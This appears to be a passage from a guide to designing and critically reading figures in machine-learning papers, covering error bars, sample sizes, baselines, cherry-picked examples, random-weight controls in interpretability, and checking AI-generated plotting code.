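| Source | Message repeated | Message not repeated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 2.11 | 2.06 | 0.05 |
| News | 2.05 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| Government | 1.41 | 1.36 | 0.05 |
| Science | 1.60 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| All | 1.99 | 1.59 | 0.40 |

The gap is much smaller within three of the four sources than it is overall. Infographics repeat their message far more often than science figures do, and people describe infographics better whether or not they repeat it, which inflates the overall gap. The gap is large for science figures, which are the most similar to figures in a machine-learning paper. But only 7 per cent of the 77 science figures (about five) repeated their message, so this is weak evidence.

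The evidence on diagrams is also correlational. *Viziometrics* (Lee, 2016) used software to sort more than 8 million figures from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, into five types. Papers with higher impact tended to include more diagrams and, to a lesser extent, more plots and photographs. Diagrams may earn a paper citations by helping people understand it. But researchers with an important result may also take more trouble over their figures, and differences between fields could produce the same pattern. To measure the effect of a diagram, someone would have to give readers the same paper with and without it.

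### Testing the figures on a colleague

An author can run a small version of the experiment by Kim and colleagues on a draft. The author gives a colleague who knows the field but hasn't heard about the project only the figures and captions, printed at their final size. After five minutes, the author takes the pages away, asks what the paper claims, and compares the answer with the one to three claims in the outline.

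If the colleague mentions a pattern that isn't among the claims, it probably stands out too much in the graph, and rewording the caption won't be enough. If they can describe every experiment but not its purpose, the captions needed takeaways. It's also worth listening for claims the colleague states more strongly than the author meant, since other readers will probably make the same mistake. Each colleague can do this only once per paper, because afterwards they know the answer, so the author should fix the obvious problems first.

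## Checking that a clear figure does not mislead

An author could follow all of this advice and still produce a very clear figure of a weak result. Greying out the other lines and stating the takeaway in the caption make the takeaway easier to grasp, whether or not it is correct. The NeurIPS (2026) paper template adds to the pressure to state one, because its sample caption includes the instruction to "add a key take-away message".

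In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda warns that looking for a great narrative tempts researchers to ignore results that contradict it. He tells authors to inform rather than persuade, and to spend a good amount of time trying to break their own case by assuming it contains a mistake and working out where. He also wants strong baselines, randomly selected examples, and a record of which results the authors predicted and which they explained afterwards. He thinks the best papers have both qualitative and quantitative evidence.

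This is good advice for an author who wants to be honest, but readers can't check most of it. They can see an error bar, or a caption that explains how the author picked the examples, but not whether the author spent a week or an afternoon looking for flaws in the result. Nanda argues that competent researchers see through hype and respect papers that admit their limitations, but an author who has a deadline and needs a job may not wait for that respect. Nanda also isn't sure whether admitting limitations makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

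### The same gap with 50 and 5,000 prompts

Suppose two methods each attempt 50 prompts. The first succeeds on 31 (62 per cent) and the second on 29 (58 per cent). The author draws a bar chart with an axis from 55 to 65 per cent, so the first bar is 7 units tall and the second is 3. The first method looks more than twice as good. If the axis started at zero, its bar would be only 7 per cent taller than the second.

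The bigger problem is the number of prompts. If the methods attempted different prompts, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 50) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 points. The gap is only 4 points. If both methods really succeeded 60 per cent of the time, a gap of two prompts or more in one direction or the other would still turn up in about three experiments out of four.

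| | 50 prompts each | 5,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 9.8 points | 0.98 points |
| Approximate 95 per cent interval | −15 to 23 points | 2.1 to 5.9 points |

With 5,000 prompts each, the same gap is convincing. The bars are identical in both cases, even if the axis starts at zero, but error bars let a reader tell the cases apart. With 50 prompts, an error bar of one standard error extends about 7 points either way, so one would run off the top of the author's axis and the other off the bottom. With 5,000 prompts, it extends 0.7 points. If the author needs a narrow axis to show a small but reliable gap, dots with error bars are better than bars, because readers judge bars by their length.

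The 5,000 prompts must also be independent. An author who runs 50 prompts a hundred times each has 5,000 results but knows little about how the methods would do on other prompts.

If both methods attempt the same prompts, as they usually do, the author should compare them prompt by prompt. Only prompts that one method solves and the other doesn't favour either method. Suppose the first method solves everything the second does, plus two more prompts. The standard error falls to about 2.8 points, but the only evidence for the first method is those two prompts, and if the methods were equally good, one or the other would win both half the time. If the first method instead wins on 12 prompts and loses on 10, the standard error is 9.4 points, so pairing has hardly helped. The caption should give the number of prompts that each method alone solved, since the bars can't show this.

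Nanda also thinks the usual threshold of p < 0.05 is too lenient. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. He cites a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74 per cent of findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated, against 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In exploratory work, he would be sceptical of any result with p of 0.001 or more. If each method is tested on separate prompts, a 4-point gap reaches p = 0.05 at about 1,150 prompts per method and p = 0.001 at about 3,240.

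### What NeurIPS asks about error bars

NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they leave out its checklist, which asks whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should answer yes only if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They can answer no if they give a reason, such as that repeating the experiment would take too much computing time.

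The guidelines also ask authors to explain how they calculated the error bars and what variation the bars capture. For example, repeating an experiment with new random seeds, the numbers that set a training run's random choices, shows how much the training varies but not how much the choice of prompts matters. Authors must also distinguish the standard deviation from the standard error. If ten training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of their mean is 0.95 points, so unlabeled bars can make the result look about three times as precise as it is.

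NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. If a method fails on one of 50 prompts, its error rate is 2 per cent and the standard error is about 2 points. An error bar extending two standard errors either way would run from −2 to 6 per cent.

Some researchers think the checklist goes too far. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to how its statistical rules have grown since 2021, when it had a single question about error bars. He considers that question reasonable because many machine learning methods involve randomness and it's good to know whether a result is stable. The bar chart supports asking about error bars, but it doesn't show that authors need all the later rules. Error bars also can't reveal an unfair comparison.

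### Baselines and chosen examples

Nanda complains that authors often show that a new technique gets decent results when they should show that it beats what people would otherwise use. He thinks this is especially common in mechanistic interpretability. Even authors who include a baseline tend to put more effort into their own method. In the bar chart, the baseline might have scored 58 per cent with default settings when a day of tuning would have raised it to 62 per cent. The chart would not show this, and with 5,000 prompts its error bars would still be small and accurate. Stating how much tuning each method received is therefore as important as including error bars.

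Greying out the less important lines can also mislead. If one of the grey lines shows a competing method that does better than the highlighted one, the author has hidden the most important result in the graph.

Examples are even easier to select. Suppose a method produces a good explanation for only 5 of the 50 prompts. The author could fill a figure with three of these, and nothing in it would be false. The chance of getting three good ones at random is about 1 in 2,000. Nanda therefore suggests including randomly selected examples for context. He makes an exception for claims that something happens at least once, since one trustworthy example is enough to prove that.

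### A confirmed prediction with the wrong explanation

Nanda gives an example of being misled himself that is harder to guard against. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two reorderings of five objects and find the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They proposed that the network stores each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and checks the product against all 120 possible answers. This generalizes the rotations in the grokking diagram. Nanda had come up with the algorithm before they got the key evidence, and he felt very confident.

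The evidence that the network used the algorithm looked strong. One figure places a heatmap of the network's scores for one answer beside two heatmaps that the algorithm predicts, and the first looks like a blend of the other two. Across all the answers, the two predicted patterns explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. The network did worse when the researchers removed the parts that the algorithm needs, but not when they removed the rest.

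Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons respond to cosets, which are sets of reorderings with something in common, such as all those that send the first object to fifth place. Roughly, each neuron signals that the answer is outside a particular set, and together they rule out all but one answer. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They also showed mathematically that scores based on cosets would correlate with the patterns that the matrix algorithm predicts. The match in the heatmaps was therefore real, but it wasn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

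One of their experiments does better. They replaced a function in the network that turns negative numbers into zero with one that makes them positive. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell. Their account predicts this because it only requires the neurons to distinguish zero from everything else. They say the matrix account doesn't predict it.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier papers had missed. They turned explanations into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. On 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0 per cent, while their own guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. They acknowledge that a failed guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, and they claim to understand only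 about half of the networks. They also ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation couldn't fit, and the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments.

This case is the best evidence that Nanda's replies don't fully answer the objection. The authors had made the prediction first, and they had several lines of evidence, both visual and numerical. The paper's Figure 1 is a clear diagram of the algorithm, including the matrix multiplication that later researchers couldn't find, and someone who only skimmed the figures would have remembered that step. But the authors had no experiment that could distinguish their explanation from its rivals. Nanda's guide asks for such experiments, but authors can only test against rivals they have thought of. Outsiders are often better at finding rival explanations, and Stander and colleagues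 thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant brain activity. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of error in research on neural networks.

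For one figure, the researchers fed 300 film reviews to a version of BERT (an older language model) with random weights. They tested many directions in its activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive, and coloured every cell with p < 0.05, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests. The resulting heatmap appears to show where the model represents sentiment, though the model has learned nothing. The earlier heatmap of 144 attention heads would have the same problem if the author marked every head with p < 0.05, because about seven would pass by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00035 for 144 heads.

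Correcting for the number of tests doesn't always help, because the baseline may be wrong. The researchers also trained probes to read sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT, and the probes did much better than random guessing at every layer. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from these at any layer. A word such as "wonderful" presumably still reveals the sentiment after random processing. A bar chart with a line at 50 per cent for guessing would have looked like strong evidence that BERT computes sentiment, and small error bars would have made it look stronger.

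To calculate the p-value, researchers count the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, add one, and divide by the number of random networks plus one. With 100 random networks, p can't go below 1/101, or about 0.0099. To reach Nanda's 0.001, they would need at least 999, which takes little compute for a small model but not for a large one.

A result can also pass the test but turn out to be weaker than it looked. The researchers repeated the experiment behind Gurnee and Tegmark's world map on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. The word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for predicting a place's location, and still gave about 0.38 after passing through layers with random weights. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so the model does add geographical information, but much of what a map like this would show was already in the word embeddings.

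Saliency maps are heatmaps meant to show which parts of an input mattered most to a model's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps can still look plausible after someone randomises the model's weights. A map that highlights the outline of a bird looks right to a person whether or not the model used the outline.

### Figures and code made with AI

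An AI tool can produce a polished graph from a wrong calculation. Suppose its code for the first method in the bar chart drops five failed attempts without warning because it can't parse the answers. The success rate rises from 62 per cent (31 out of 50) to 69 per cent (31 out of 45). The labels, colours and caption can all be perfect, and redrawing the graph from the same processed data won't reveal the error.

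Nanda tries to re-implement key experiments from scratch wherever he can, or to get the same evidence in a somewhat different way. In September 2025, he advised newcomers to re-implement by hand any key experiment that an AI had mostly written. This takes time, but only the few results that the paper depends on need it. A second AI tool working only from a written description could do it faster, though it might misread the description in the same way as the first. For the bar chart, reading the 50 raw answers and counting the successes would be enough.

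Columbia University's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* sets a less demanding standard for one research group. Members must know their code and experiments well enough to answer a reasonable first follow-up question without asking an AI assistant. One such question is "How many prompts are in this bar?", and answering it would reveal the five missing prompts.

Readers often won't know that an AI tool made a figure. NeurIPS asks authors to declare language models used as an important, original or non-standard part of the core methods, but not those used only for writing, editing or formatting. An author could reasonably treat plotting code as formatting, even though it may determine which data the reader sees.

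### A checklist for someone else's figure

1. Read the limits of the axis and write the gap down as a number before looking at the shapes again.
2. Find out how many independent prompts, models or training runs the graph covers, and what its error bars mean. If there are none, the standard error of the difference between two success rates near 50 per cent is about 70/√n points, where n is the number of separate prompts per method.
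3. Ask what the best existing method would score after the same amount of tuning. For a claim about a model's internals, ask what a network with random weights would score.
4. Check how the author chose the examples. If the caption doesn't explain, assume that they are the best ones.
5. Look for the number of things the author tested, especially if the figure highlights only a few.
6. Think of another explanation that would produce the same picture, and look for an experiment in the paper that rules it out.
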